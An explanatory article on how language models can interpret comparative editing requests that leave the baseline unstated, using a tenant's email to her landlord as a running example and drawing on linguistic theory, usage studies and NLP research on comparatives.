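# How language models should interpret comparative requests with no stated baseline

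## What a request such as "make it safer" leaves unsaid

People use language models to revise things they already have, such as a letter, a computer program or a lesson plan. Many of these requests are comparative requests, which ask the model to change something along a scale, as in "make it shorter", "make it less biased" or "make it safer". The property is the scale that the adjective names, such as length, bias or safety.

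A comparative relates two things. One ladder is safer than another, or safer than it was before someone repaired a rung. What follows "than" is the baseline, and users often leave it out. A comparative with no "than" phrase is called an incomplete comparative, and the listener supplies its baseline from context. People routinely do this with little trouble, and linguists have studied how.

Suppose someone gives a model the plans for a garden swing and types "make it safer". The user hasn't said whether the swing should be safer than the current plan, the swings sold in shops, or some standard they have read about. Lowering the seat a little would be enough on one reading, while another might need a new frame. People also disagree about what counts as safe, just as they disagree about what counts as "less biased". The parts of the problem are easier to see in a simpler case, where the property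 is something anyone can count.

### An email to a landlord

A tenant has written her landlord a 240-word email about a boiler that keeps failing. It gives the dates of three breakdowns, mentions a plumber's visit that did not help, asks for a repair by Friday, offers two times when she will be at home, and thanks the landlord for mending a window in the spring. She pastes it into a chat with a language model and adds "make it more concise". The model has to determine which quality of the email to change, what baseline to compare it with, how much to change it, and what must stay the same.

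Even the word "concise" leaves some doubt about which property the user wants changed. A concise email is arguably one that makes its points in few words, but an email can also become shorter by making fewer points. Deleting the dates of the breakdowns would lower the word count without making the remaining text more economical. Word count will stand in for conciseness here because it is simple to check. Users can be even vaguer about the property. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) describes students who asked ChatGPT to evaluate an essay and made little effort to say whether they meant its content, organization or clarity.

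The request also leaves the baseline unstated, and at least four are possible in the tenant's situation. The numbers are made up but plausible.

- The current draft, at 240 words.
- Her own earlier draft, at 180 words, which she expanded last night and now prefers.
- The usual length of emails that report a repair, say 120 words.
- A limit she has in mind, say 150 words, because the letting agency's web form accepts no more.

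These candidates can call for different results. The table shows which of them a rewrite of a given length would satisfy.

| Length of the rewrite | Shorter than the current draft (240) | Shorter than the earlier draft (180) | Within the limit (150) | Shorter than usual (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 words | yes | no | no | no |
| 170 words | yes | yes | no | no |
| 140 words | yes | yes | yes | no |
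| 110 words | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A rewrite of 110 words passes in every column, so cutting hard protects against picking the wrong baseline. But the columns record only whether a rewrite is shorter than the baseline, not whether it cuts too much. A tenant who wanted a light trim of her current draft would be unhappy to lose more than half of it, so a model in doubt should not always cut hard.

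The model also has unequal access to the possible baselines. The current draft is in the conversation, but the earlier draft is there only if the tenant pasted that in too. The model can estimate the usual length from the many emails in its training data. It has no access to the limit on the web form, because the tenant hasn't mentioned it.

Choosing a baseline doesn't settle how much to change. Rewrites of 239, 200 and 40 words are all shorter than 240 words. A degree word such as "slightly" or "much" narrows the range. The tenant didn't include one, but some users do. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) lists a real request to make a text "much more informal".

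She also didn't say what must stay the same. The Friday deadline and the two times for a visit surely have to stay. The thanks for the window are harder to judge. They are unrelated to the boiler, so they are an obvious cut, but she may have included them to keep the landlord friendly.

Users sometimes supply the missing details after a model has guessed wrong. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) includes a message from a student whose intent ChatGPT had misread. The student explained that ChatGPT should "keep the whole essay" and take out around 300 words, which specified both how much to change and what to keep.

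### "Formal" and "more formal"

Two short formulas make the role of the baseline exact. Let m(x) stand for the measured level of a property in a text x, so that a higher m means more of the property. The plain adjective, the form without "more" or "-er", applies when the text reaches a threshold θ:

"x is formal" means m(x) ≥ θ

The threshold depends on the context, and in particular on the comparison class, the set of things against which people judge the adjective. An email that is formal for a note to a neighbour may be casual for a letter to a court. The comparative has a different condition:

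"the new text is more formal" means m(new) > m(baseline)

Suppose formality runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold for a formal letter to a landlord is 6. A rewrite that moves a draft from 3 to 4 is more formal than the draft but still not formal. If the rewrite instead moves a draft from 8 to 7, the result is formal but less so than the draft. The comparative formula doesn't include the threshold, although a user who types "more formal" may well want a text that is formal outright.

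For conciseness, m(x) is minus the number of words, so that shorter texts have higher values. A 210-word rewrite of the tenant's email (m = −210) is more concise than the current draft (m = −240) but not the earlier draft (m = −180). A rewrite must have fewer than 180 words to be more concise than the earlier draft, whereas one of exactly 150 words is within the web form's limit.

The comparative formula includes the property, in m, and the baseline. It sets no upper limit on m(new), so an email consisting of the single word "Boiler!" would satisfy it. It also has no term for the deadline, the greeting or the tone. A rewrite can therefore satisfy the formula and still disappoint the user, either by taking the property too far or by losing something else the user wanted to keep.

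### Overshoot and over-editing

A model overshoots when it changes the requested property more than the user wanted. Suppose the tenant hoped for about 180 words and the model returns 90. The email keeps every fact and its polite tone, but the sentences have become clipped.

Over-editing is changing things that the request gave no reason to change. For example, a model might return a message with the 180 words the user hoped for, but change "Hi Tom" to "Dear Sir" and add a threat to withhold the rent if the repair isn't done by Friday. Checking the word count would reveal a message that had been cut too short, but not the added threat.

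The two failures can occur together, and they can be hard to tell apart when the request is to shorten a text, because cutting words can also cut content. If a 90-word version leaves out the thanks for the window, the request gave some reason to cut them. But if they would have fit at the length she wanted, their loss is a result of the overshoot. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* makes much the same distinction in its full title, which uses "miscalibration" for errors of amount and "side effects" for unwanted changes elsewhere.

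Over-editing is easier to see in computer code, because researchers can establish how small a sufficient change would be. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses the term for a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In the paper's opening example, changing one line fixes a bug in a function. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, including checks on the input. Both versions pass the same five tests, so the extra code was not needed to pass them.

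Zhu and colleagues then gave the same task to 20 leading models. Among the models whose five attempts all passed the tests, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. That spread suggests a difference in the models' habits more than anything in the task. "Fix this function" is not a comparative request, and the landlord email has no known minimal edit to compare against, so the result is only a reason for caution in the tenant's case.

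### How common such requests are

Published counts of chatbot use sort messages by task, not grammar, so they show only indirectly how many comparative requests people send. The largest is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and academic co-authors. It draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and automated classifiers sorted the messages without any researcher reading them. In about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text rather than compose something new, according to National Review's report on the study. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025.

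The two-thirds figure is too broad to be a count of comparative requests because it includes translation, which is not comparative. The study's narrower label for editing or critiquing user-provided text covers 10.6% of all messages, or a little under two-fifths of the writing category. In its classifier instructions, OpenAI illustrates that label with "Please shorten this paragraph", which is comparative, and with a request to proofread an article, which is not. OpenAI also uses "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" in those instructions as an example of a message that gives ChatGPT a task.

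United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the daily volume in its title. At 10.6% of 2.5 billion, that label would cover about 265 million messages a day, so even a small part of it would be a great many requests.

Writing fell from 34.1% of consumer ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which is based on files OpenAI released in October 2026. If two-thirds of writing requests still concerned the user's own text, such requests would make up about 14% of the total, but that is an extrapolation from the older study. The two series do not match exactly because OpenAI restated the earlier months, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The data also exclude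 company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

All these shares concern text that the user supplies, but people also make comparative requests about what the model has just written. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 26.51% of all user messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, retry an earlier request and include feedback on the previous answer. These make up more than a third of the messages that follow an opening request. Some of this feedback, such as "you forgot the second question", isn't comparative.

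Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, comes closer to the tenant's wording. He took edit requests from WildChat and tested whether models could predict them from the conversation so far. As a crude comparison, he also tried the same list of guesses on every conversation, beginning with "Make it shorter and more concise." That guess covered everything the user had asked for in 6% of the 1,136 test requests, even though the conversations concerned all sorts of material, most often computer code. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, seven participants (9.1%) asked ChatGPT to shorten or remove text.

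Real edit requests are also brief. The median length in Kikuta's test set is 41 characters, and about half of the requests contain a single requirement. He counts shortening among the edits that add nothing a reader could not infer from the conversation. That may be true of the wish for a shorter text, which a model can often guess, but the tenant never typed her 150-word limit, so a reader could not infer it.

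## How people find the missing point of comparison

When people compare things in speech, they usually leave out the baseline. Hohaus (2015), in *Context and Composition*, cites a count of adult speech in which comparatives with no "than" phrase outnumbered those with a short one ("older than Peter") by about four to one, and those with a full clause ("older than Peter is") by about eleven to one. Comparatives with no "than" phrase are also the first that children use. Three American and three German children began to use them at a little over three years old on average, about a year before superlatives such as "oldest". In one of Hohaus's examples, a boy of two and a half tells his father to put something in the wash and, when asked why, answers "it will be cleaner". He obviously means cleaner than before the wash, though nobody has said how clean it is already.

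### A slot for the listener to fill

Some comparatives without "than" have no baseline for the listener to find. Sheldon distinguished these from comparatives that do have one in 1945, and the linguist Roger Schwarzschild took up the distinction in 2010. "It's cooler here" is an incomplete comparative, because a listener must know what "here" is cooler than to fully understand it. "Higher education" is an absolute comparative, because it names a kind of education and nobody needs to ask what it is higher than. A request for a leaflet about higher education is therefore not a comparative request.

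Schwarzschild's incomplete comparatives vary in grammatical form. "Work harder!" is a command, and its baseline is presumably how hard the hearer is working now. "A more comprehensive plan" is a noun phrase, and its baseline is probably another plan.

One explanation of such cases is that the speaker has a complete "than" phrase in mind and leaves it unpronounced, as people leave out "swim" at the end of "Ann can swim and Bob can too". Schwarzschild instead treats the baseline as an implicit argument, which is information that a word's meaning calls for and that the listener supplies without having to recover any wording. With "We won", for example, the listener has to know which match the speaker means, but needn't settle on "Saturday's game" or any other phrase for it.

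An implicit argument explains "Work harder!" better than deleted words do. Deleted words usually repeat something just said, but a coach can shout "Work harder!" at a rower who has heard nothing else all morning. It would also be hard to say which words were deleted, since "than you are", "than now" and "than that" would all fit. Children learn comparatives like "it will be cleaner" before those with a spoken "than" clause, which arguably supports this explanation too. If the shorter comparatives hid a complete clause, one might expect children to master them no earlier. But children also hear the shorter kind far more often, which could explain the order by itself.

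Whether the missing baseline consists of deleted words or is an implicit argument affects where a language model should look for it. Deleted words would have to appear somewhere in the conversation, whereas an implicit argument can take its value from a pasted document, general knowledge about emails to landlords, or a situation nobody has described.

### Where the value comes from

Hohaus represents the slot as a free variable, a placeholder in the grammar whose value comes from the context. If c is the placeholder, "Mary is older" is true when

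age(Mary) > c

If someone has just said that Peter is twenty-five, the placeholder c is 25 years. Its value can change within a sentence. In "Whenever John wrote a letter to Mary, she answered two days later", which Hohaus takes from the linguist Barbara Partee, c is the date of whichever letter Mary is answering. "Make each paragraph shorter" has the same structure. Each paragraph has its own baseline, so halving only the longest one would not be enough.

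Speakers can also narrow the choice of comparison without using "than". Hohaus imagines a conversation about three German politicians, Steinbrück, Gabriel and Steinmeier. "Steinmeier is older" could compare him with either of the others, and it is false if the comparison is with Steinbrück, the oldest of the three. "Compared to Gabriel, Steinmeier is older" leaves only the comparison with Gabriel. In Hohaus's analysis, the opening phrase adds a presupposition, meaning that the speaker takes for granted that the situation under discussion involves a comparison with Gabriel. Any other point of comparison would clash with that presupposition. The phrase therefore works by ruling out the alternatives, whereas "than Gabriel" gives the point of comparison directly.

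Zhang and Zhang, in *Comparative morphemes are additive particles*, give "-er" itself a larger role in how listeners find the baseline, and liken it to "another". Someone who eats another apple eats one in addition to an apple the listener already has in mind. In the same way, "taller" expresses an increase over a height that is already salient. Both words presuppose the item they add to. "I didn't eat a bar of chocolate. Then I ate more" sounds odd because the first sentence provides no amount for "more" to add to. The presupposition remains even when the speaker only raises a possibility. "It is possible that Lucy is taller" still requires somebody for Lucy to be taller than, just as "it is possible that another girl came" requires an earlier girl.

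The accounts disagree about which values can serve as the baseline. Zhang and Zhang give the example "Mary is not 6 feet tall. Lucy is taller." The natural reading is that Lucy is taller than Mary, who may be well under six feet. If the baseline could be any height from the context, the second sentence could also mean that Lucy is taller than six feet. Adding "than that" makes this reading possible. Zhang and Zhang conclude that without a "than" phrase the baseline has to be the measurement of a counterpart, in this case Mary's height. Similarly, "Mary is not tall. Lucy is taller" does not mean that Lucy is above the threshold for "tall". They suggest that this threshold is not salient enough to be the baseline.

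Suppose the tenant from the previous section writes "this isn't a 150-word email, make it shorter". By Zhang and Zhang's reasoning, the baseline is the email's current length. She surely wants to get down to 150 words, but that figure is her target rather than the baseline. A bare number can sometimes be the baseline, though. "The limit is 150 words and my email is longer" is natural English, and it compares the email with the limit. Perhaps a limit counts as an item with its own place on the scale, whereas "6 feet" in a denial about Mary only measures her. Either way, a model can't just take the nearest number in the conversation as the baseline, because the words around a number affect its role.

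### Why the usual baseline is the thing as it stands

"Make it shorter" differs from "Mary is older" in that it asks for a change. Kennedy and Levin, in *Measure of Change*, analyse verbs of change such as "cool" and "widen", most of which come from adjectives. They propose that these verbs share a function that measures how far an object moves along a scale in the course of an event. If m is the level of the property, as before, then

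change in x = m(x at the end) − m(x at the start)

In *The composition of incremental change*, Kennedy gives the example "The canyon widened 30 kilometers," which means that the canyon became 30 kilometers wider than it was, not that it ended up 30 kilometers wide. The starting width becomes the zero point of a new scale, and the verb describes how far the canyon's width rises above it. The direction of the scale depends on the adjective the verb comes from, so a canyon that narrows has a positive change in narrowness.

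If m is again minus the word count, a model that cuts the tenant's email from 240 words to 200 changes m by −200 − (−240) = 40. If the model returns 260 words instead, m changes by −20 and the email is less concise.

Kennedy and Levin do not discuss requests to a language model, but their measure supplies a reason to treat the current state as the default baseline. "Make it shorter" is a request for an event in which the email goes from one length to another, and every such event starts from the length the email already has. That length is therefore available as a baseline even if the conversation contains no other. The alternatives may not exist, since the tenant may never have written an earlier draft and the web form may have no limit.

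The current state has another advantage as a baseline, which is that a request measured against it can't already be satisfied, since no email is shorter than itself. Other baselines can make a request pointless. If the tenant's only point of comparison were a 300-word limit, her 240-word email would already be within it. The current draft is also about as salient as anything in the conversation, since she has just pasted it in, so it meets Zhang and Zhang's condition too.

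Hohaus discusses a similar case from the linguist Irene Heim, in which the writer has a twelve-page draft and the final paper must be "exactly two pages longer". The final paper doesn't exist yet, and readers count from the draft. Hohaus notes that the sentence is still ambiguous. It can mean that the paper must be exactly fourteen pages long, or that it must be at least fourteen.

The current state is therefore a default, not a rule of grammar. The tenant can write "make it shorter than my first version" to replace the starting length with another baseline. She can't write "shorten it than my first version", because the verb's meaning already includes the starting point. In principle, then, "shorten", "simplify" and "soften" are clearer evidence of the baseline than "make it" followed by a comparative, but people typing in a hurry probably don't choose between the two forms so carefully.

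### When the default gives the wrong baseline

Suppose the tenant pastes both of her drafts, the current one at 240 words and last night's at 180, and writes, "Last night's was better. This one rambles. Make it more concise." "It" refers to the current draft, so the default baseline is 240 words. But a 200-word rewrite would meet that baseline and still be longer than the draft she prefers, so 180 words is the more sensible baseline given her complaint.

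If she had written "go back to last night's version and make it more concise", the baseline would again be 180 words, but now the default would produce it, because the object is the earlier draft and the starting point is that draft's own length. Some apparent failures of the default are mistakes about what "it" refers to.

The baseline is harder to identify when the model itself has made the text longer. Suppose the tenant asks for a more polite version of her 240-word email, gets back 300 words, and then types "make it shorter". A 260-word version would be shorter than the current draft. But she never asked for a longer email, so she may well be objecting to the added length. If so, the baseline is her original text, even though the model's draft is more recent.

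The starting point can also be missing altogether. "Write my landlord a shorter email this time" is a request for a new email, which has no length until the model writes it. The phrase "this time" refers to an earlier email, a counterpart of the kind Zhang and Zhang describe. If the tenant hasn't included that email, the model can only estimate its length.

People handle cases like these by weighing clues against habit. The most detailed account of how they might do it concerns plain adjectives.

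### Weighing several candidates

On a winter day of 50°F (10°C), "it's warm" may be true relative to other winter days and false relative to the whole year. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, asked how listeners work out which comparison class a speaker has in mind. They treat it as a problem of Bayesian inference, in which a listener combines what was likely beforehand with how well each possibility explains the words. Their equation is

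L(x, c | u, k) ∝ S(u | x, c) · P(x | k) · P(c | k)

Take a listener who hears "he's tall" about a basketball player.

- u is the utterance, "he's tall", and k is the knowledge that he plays basketball.
- x is his height and c is the comparison class, either basketball players or people in general. The listener has to infer both.
- P(x | k) is how likely each height is for a basketball player.
- P(c | k) is how likely each comparison class is before the speaker says anything.
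- S(u | x, c) is how likely a speaker would be to say "tall" about someone of that height, with that class in mind.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the three numbers for every combination of height and class, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The speaker in the equation can say "tall", say "short" or say nothing, and tends to choose whichever option tells the listener most about the height for the least effort. Because the speaker could have said nothing, the listener can assume that the height was worth mentioning.

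Most basketball players are tall for people, so a speaker who is comparing them with people in general will often have reason to call one tall. A speaker who is comparing them with each other will call only the tallest of them tall. A listener who hears a basketball player called "tall" should therefore lean towards "tall for a person". Few basketball players are short for people, so "short" probably means short for a basketball player. The pattern reverses for jockeys, where "short" probably means short for a person and "tall" probably means tall for a jockey.

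Tessler and Goodman also tried a simpler model of the listener, which ignores the speaker's choices and uses only which facts are likelier. Because basketball players are more likely to be tall than people in general, this model predicts that a listener would take "tall" to mean tall for a basketball player. This is the opposite of the other model's prediction, so an experiment could distinguish the two.

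The researchers recruited 837 people online and kept the answers of 750. Each participant read 36 short scenes, such as one in which John sees a basketball player and Mary says "They're tall", and then completed the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___". The 540 items paired each of 270 categories, from jockeys to ice cream, with two opposite adjectives. In 59.7% of usable answers, people named the specific category from the scene, such as basketball players. Most of the other answers named something broader. As the speaker-based equation predicts, people gave broader classes when the adjective matched expectations, as with a tall basketball player or a short jockey, and narrower ones when it didn't. For categories in the middle, such as soccer players, the adjective made no clear difference.

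The equation's fit depends heavily on P(c | k), the starting probabilities of the classes. With equal starting probabilities, it explained about 14% of the variation between items. Tessler and Goodman also tested a version that favoured categories with common names, which explained about 22%, and one that favoured everyday categories such as "dog", which lie between narrow ones like "poodle" and broad ones like "animal". That version explained 71%, and combining both preferences explained 77%. So reasoning about what a speaker would bother to mention gets the direction right, but most of the fit comes from which comparisons people already find natural. If comparatives are similar, a habit such as starting from the current draft could help a model interpret requests more than subtle reasoning about the user would.

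Only some kinds of context can override such habits. *Warm (for winter)* (Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman, 2017) reports an earlier experiment in which 264 people chose between two supplied comparison classes, such as days in winter and days of the year. For half of them, an extra sentence brought up the broader class, for example by mentioning that the speaker checks the weather every day. The extra sentence made no systematic difference to their choices.

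In an experiment by Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, reported in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, about 200 people saw pictures of either assorted dogs or only Great Danes, then read that a friend had called a distant Great Dane big. Those who saw assorted dogs compared it with dogs in general much more often. The sentence "That's a big Great Dane" also gave a stronger clue that the comparison was with other Great Danes than "That Great Dane is big", where the speaker may have used the name just to point out the animal.

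A draft the tenant has pasted in may therefore matter more as a point of comparison than one she mentions in passing. This is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks and neither involved drafts.

### The landlord email with numbers

We can apply the same reasoning to the tenant's request, but only as an illustration. Tessler and Goodman tested plain adjectives and comparison classes, not comparatives and baselines, and the probabilities below are made up.

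A language model can count the words in the email, so there is no unknown height to infer and x drops out. The comparison class c gives way to a baseline b:

P(b | u, k) ∝ S(u | b, k) · P(b | k)

P(b | k) is how likely the tenant is to have baseline b in mind, given the conversation. S(u | b, k) is how likely she would be, with that baseline in mind, to type "make it more concise" without stating the baseline. Tessler and Goodman point out that a speaker can save the effort of naming the comparison class when the listener is likely to infer it. By that logic, the tenant doesn't need to mention the current draft, but she would probably mention the web form's limit if she were thinking of it, because nobody could guess it.

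The table covers the case where she has pasted only the current draft and the case where she has pasted both drafts and said she prefers the earlier one. Each calculation multiplies a baseline's starting probability by the chance that she would leave that baseline unsaid.

| Baseline | Current draft only | Share | Both drafts, earlier one preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current draft (240 words) | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 77% | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 25% |
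| Earlier draft (180) | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 4% | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | 67% |
| Web form's limit (150) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 4% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2% |
| Usual length (120) | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 15% | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 6% |

In the first situation the products add up to 0.52, and the current draft's share is 0.40 / 0.52, or 77%. This default is clearly the most likely baseline, though nearly one tenant in four would have something else in mind. In the second situation the earlier draft is more likely than the current one, because the tenant's stated preference raises the earlier draft's starting probability, and having that draft in view makes her more likely to think she needn't name it.

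In the first situation, the probability that she has the limit in mind falls from 20% to 4%, because her silence is evidence against it. If she does have it in mind, a model that reasons this way will misunderstand her.

Requests that some baselines would make pointless are a closer parallel to the basketball players example. Suppose the pasted draft had only 140 words, so that it was already shorter than the earlier draft and within the limit. Hardly anyone asks for what they already have, so the chance that she would make the request with either of those baselines in mind falls to about zero. With the other figures from the first situation unchanged, there would be an 83% chance that she means shorter than the current draft and a 17% chance that she means shorter than the usual length. The draft's length has changed the likely meaning of the request, even though the wording is the same.

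### Baselines that the speaker never stated

Tessler and Goodman assume that the speaker wants the listener to understand, but advertisers sometimes have reason to leave the baseline vague. A hypothetical detergent slogan, "gets clothes cleaner", could mean cleaner than rival brands get them or just cleaner than before the wash. A shopper who concludes that the detergent beats its rivals has supplied a baseline that the advertiser never stated and may be unable to defend.

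Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, tested how people respond to advertisements that make comparisons with no stated baseline. Consumers who were highly involved in processing an advertisement tended to complete the comparison as they read, and so drew conclusions that the claim did not support. Less involved consumers also appeared to be deceived, but they may have completed the comparison only later, when the researcher's questions prompted them to. In a second experiment, by contrast, claims with an inconspicuous qualification misled only the less involved consumers.

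A tenant who wants her email fixed has no such reason to be vague, so the point about deception doesn't apply to her, but the effect of the questions might. Tessler and Goodman's participants had to complete "relative to other ___", so they had to name a class even if they had understood "they're tall" without settling on one. In pilot tests without the word "other", many people named a single individual, such as a short friend, which suggests the form of the question shaped the answers. If a model asks the tenant "more concise than what?", she may likewise come up with a baseline she didn't have in mind when she wrote the request.

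## Whether "more formal" means "formal"

A model can find the right baseline and still misread a comparative request by treating "more formal" as if it were "formal". Suppose the tenant's email is at 3 on the 0-to-10 formality scale, a letter again counts as formal from 6 up, and she types "make it more formal". A model that takes the comparative literally can stop at 4 or 5, perhaps by changing "Hi Tom" to "Hello Tom" and expanding a few contractions, while one that reads the request as "make it formal" has to reach at least 6. Or the model may have a fixed target, such as a standard business letter at 8, and rewrite every draft to match it.

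The table shows what each reading requires for three different drafts.

| Formality of the draft | "More formal than the draft" | "Formal" (threshold 6) | Fixed target (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | anything above 3 | 6 or more | 8 |
| 7 | anything above 7 | no change needed | 8 |
| 9 | anything above 9 | no change needed | 8, so less formal |

Aiming for a fixed level of formality will make a casual draft more formal, as the user asked, though it may overshoot. But if the letter's formality is already at 9, above the target, this approach will make it less formal.

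### Why "taller" does not imply "tall"

Only the plain adjective, not the comparative, depends on a threshold θ, as the formulas for "John is tall" and "Ann is taller than Bob" in *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020) also show. If Ann is 150 cm, Bob is 145 cm and θ is 175 cm, Ann is taller than Bob but not tall, so "tall" doesn't follow from "taller". Some people will still conclude from "Sue is taller than Bill" that Sue is tall.

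For some adjectives the comparative really does imply the plain form. Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, separates relative adjectives such as "tall", whose thresholds shift with the context, from absolute adjectives, whose plain forms refer to the minimum or maximum of a scale. "Wet" is absolute, because strictly speaking any water at all makes a towel wet. If m is the amount of water, then a towel that is wetter than a bath mat satisfies

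m(towel) > m(mat) ≥ 0

so there must be some water in the towel, and it is wet. "Dry" refers to the other end of the scale, where there is no water left. If the towel is drier than the mat, the mat can't be completely dry, but the towel may still be damp.

The word "completely" helps identify adjectives that refer to a maximum. "Completely dry" and "completely neutral" sound natural, "completely long" does not, and "completely formal" is doubtful. So "make it more neutral" has an endpoint that "make it longer" lacks, and a user who asks for a more neutral text might be glad to get a completely neutral one. Even for absolute adjectives, the comparative and the plain form are different requests. A wet floor already satisfies "make it wet", but someone who says "make it wetter" wants more water.

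### How well models draw these inferences

Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) studied how models handle such inferences in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* They made 4,304 problems by filling templates with different names, adjectives and numbers. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and several sizes of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Swallow, which is Llama with extra training on Japanese.

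"Taro is heavier than Hanako" does not imply that Taro is heavy. Mikami and colleagues excluded absolute adjectives from their templates because those adjectives would have made some of these inferences valid. The models still often treated the inferences as valid. The researchers suggest that the overlap in wording may have caused the error. In Japanese, the adjective has the same form in both sentences, so "Taro-wa Hanako-yori omoi" (Taro is heavier than Hanako) contains every word of "Taro-wa omoi" (Taro is heavy). English marks the difference with "heavier", so the error may be less common there.

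Another Japanese construction, with "izyoo-ni" in place of "yori", presupposes that the second person also has the property. In that form, "Taro is heavier than Hanako" does imply that Hanako is heavy. GPT-4o usually missed this implication. Its accuracy was 4.9%, rising to 23.0% when it translated the sentences into logical formulas before answering.

All of these models are from 2024 and far behind current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. The test also measures reasoning about sentences rather than editing, so a model could solve every problem and still respond to every request for "more formal" text by rewriting it in the same business-letter style.

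### "Lighter" as a direction

One way to keep "lighter" apart from "light" is to have a model produce a change instead of a result. Winn and Muresan (2018), in *‘Lighter’ Can Still Be Dark*, did this for colours. A colour on a screen consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue light, so it can be treated as a point in a three-dimensional space. Their neural network takes a reference colour r and a comparative such as "lighter", and outputs an arrow w. Every colour on the line

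r + k·w, with k greater than 0

counts as lighter than r, and a larger k means lighter still. If the reference is a deep navy, Winn and Muresan note, people imagine something much closer to navy than to sky blue. "Light blue", by contrast, covers roughly the same set of colours wherever one starts.

The direction of the arrow also depends on the reference colour. The network learned a different direction for "darker" from teal samples than from pink ones, so "darker" did not always mean lowering all three numbers equally. Something similar may be true of text, since making a joke more formal probably takes different edits from making a complaint more formal.

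The colour data contained no comparatives, so Winn and Muresan had to construct some. They started from an online survey by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which people typed names for colour samples. A cleaned version has 821 names, with about 600 samples each. Winn and Muresan reasoned that a colour people call "light blue" must be lighter than some ordinary blue, so they turned "blue" and "light blue" into the triple (blue, "lighter", light blue). Names such as "cobalt blue" didn't qualify, because people don't think of cobalt blue as "more cobalt" than the average blue. This produced 415 triples, with 79 reference colours and 81 comparatives.

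This method's output has the form of a comparative, but its training examples have fixed targets based on the plain adjective. For every sample of blue, the right answer in training was the direction to the average light blue, so a dark blue and a bright blue had different directions but the same target. Training also encouraged the network to make the length of each output about equal to the distance to that target.

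Wu and Ong (2020), in *Pragmatically Informative Color Generation by Grounding Contextual Modifiers*, used the same data for a model that takes a listener into account. A network based on the 2018 design proposes several new colours. A second network acts as the listener and tries to work back from each proposal to the reference colour. The model then chooses the proposal c with the highest value of

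L(r | c, word)^λ × S(c | r, word)^(1−λ)

where S is the first network's score for the proposal, L is the listener's score for recovering the reference, and λ, set at 0.33, controls how much the listener counts. Being able to recover the starting point is a sensible requirement for a comparative. If every blue turned into the same light blue, no listener could tell which blue it had been.

The table compares the two models. The direction score is the cosine similarity between the model's arrow and the correct one. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The colour difference is Delta-E, which measures how different two colours look to people. Differences of up to 1 are too small to see, and those from 2 to 10 are visible.

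| Test case | Direction, 2018 | Direction, 2020 | Colour difference, 2018 | Colour difference, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and word seen together in training | 0.68 | 0.93 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Both seen, but never together | 0.68 | 0.83 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| New reference colour | 0.40 | 0.80 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| New word | 0.41 | 0.69 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Both new | −0.21 | 0.56 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.86 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

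The 2018 model did well with familiar words in new pairings, which suggests that it had learned something general about "lighter" or "paler". When both the colour and the comparative were new, its arrows pointed slightly the wrong way on average, although this test had only 11 triples. The model also did worse with comparatives that name another colour, such as "bluer".

The listener raised the overall direction score of Wu and Ong's model only from 0.855 to 0.859, so most of the later improvement did not come from it. It helped more with new reference colours (0.75 to 0.80) and new words (0.60 to 0.69). The final colours were only a little closer to the target overall than in 2018, and for new words they were further away.

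Wu and Ong also describe the data differently. Their example triple is (green, "dirty", dirty green), with a plain adjective where Winn and Muresan have a comparative. The same colours can illustrate either because each pair has only one destination.

### Editing data that merge the two requests

Text-editing datasets from 2023 merge the two forms more openly. In *CoEDIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained models on about 82,000 examples, each consisting of an instruction, a source text and an edited text. They took the pairs of texts from existing collections and gave each pair an instruction chosen at random from a list of wordings for the task. The list for formality includes both "Make this formal" and "Make this more formal". Other lists include both "Make the sentence simple" and "Make this simpler", or both "Make the sentence clear" and "Make the sentence clearer".

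In one formality example, the source begins "omg i love that song" and the edited text ends "I am listening to it at this moment". The correct answer is the same whichever formality wording the instruction uses, so training gives the model no reason to respond to the wordings differently. The examples come from a collection that pairs informal sentences with formal ones, so "more formal" usually comes with a fully formal text. A partly formal version that dropped the "omg" but kept the contractions would count as a worse answer.

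The list for making texts neutral includes "Make this text less biased" and "Neutralize this text". Treating those two as the same request is easier to defend, because "neutral" has an endpoint and someone who wants less bias may want none. That reasoning doesn't apply to formality or simplicity.

*MEDIT* (Raheja, Alikaniotis and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to seven languages, with 14 to 27 interchangeable instructions for each task in each language. It covered grammar correction, simplification and paraphrasing but not formality.

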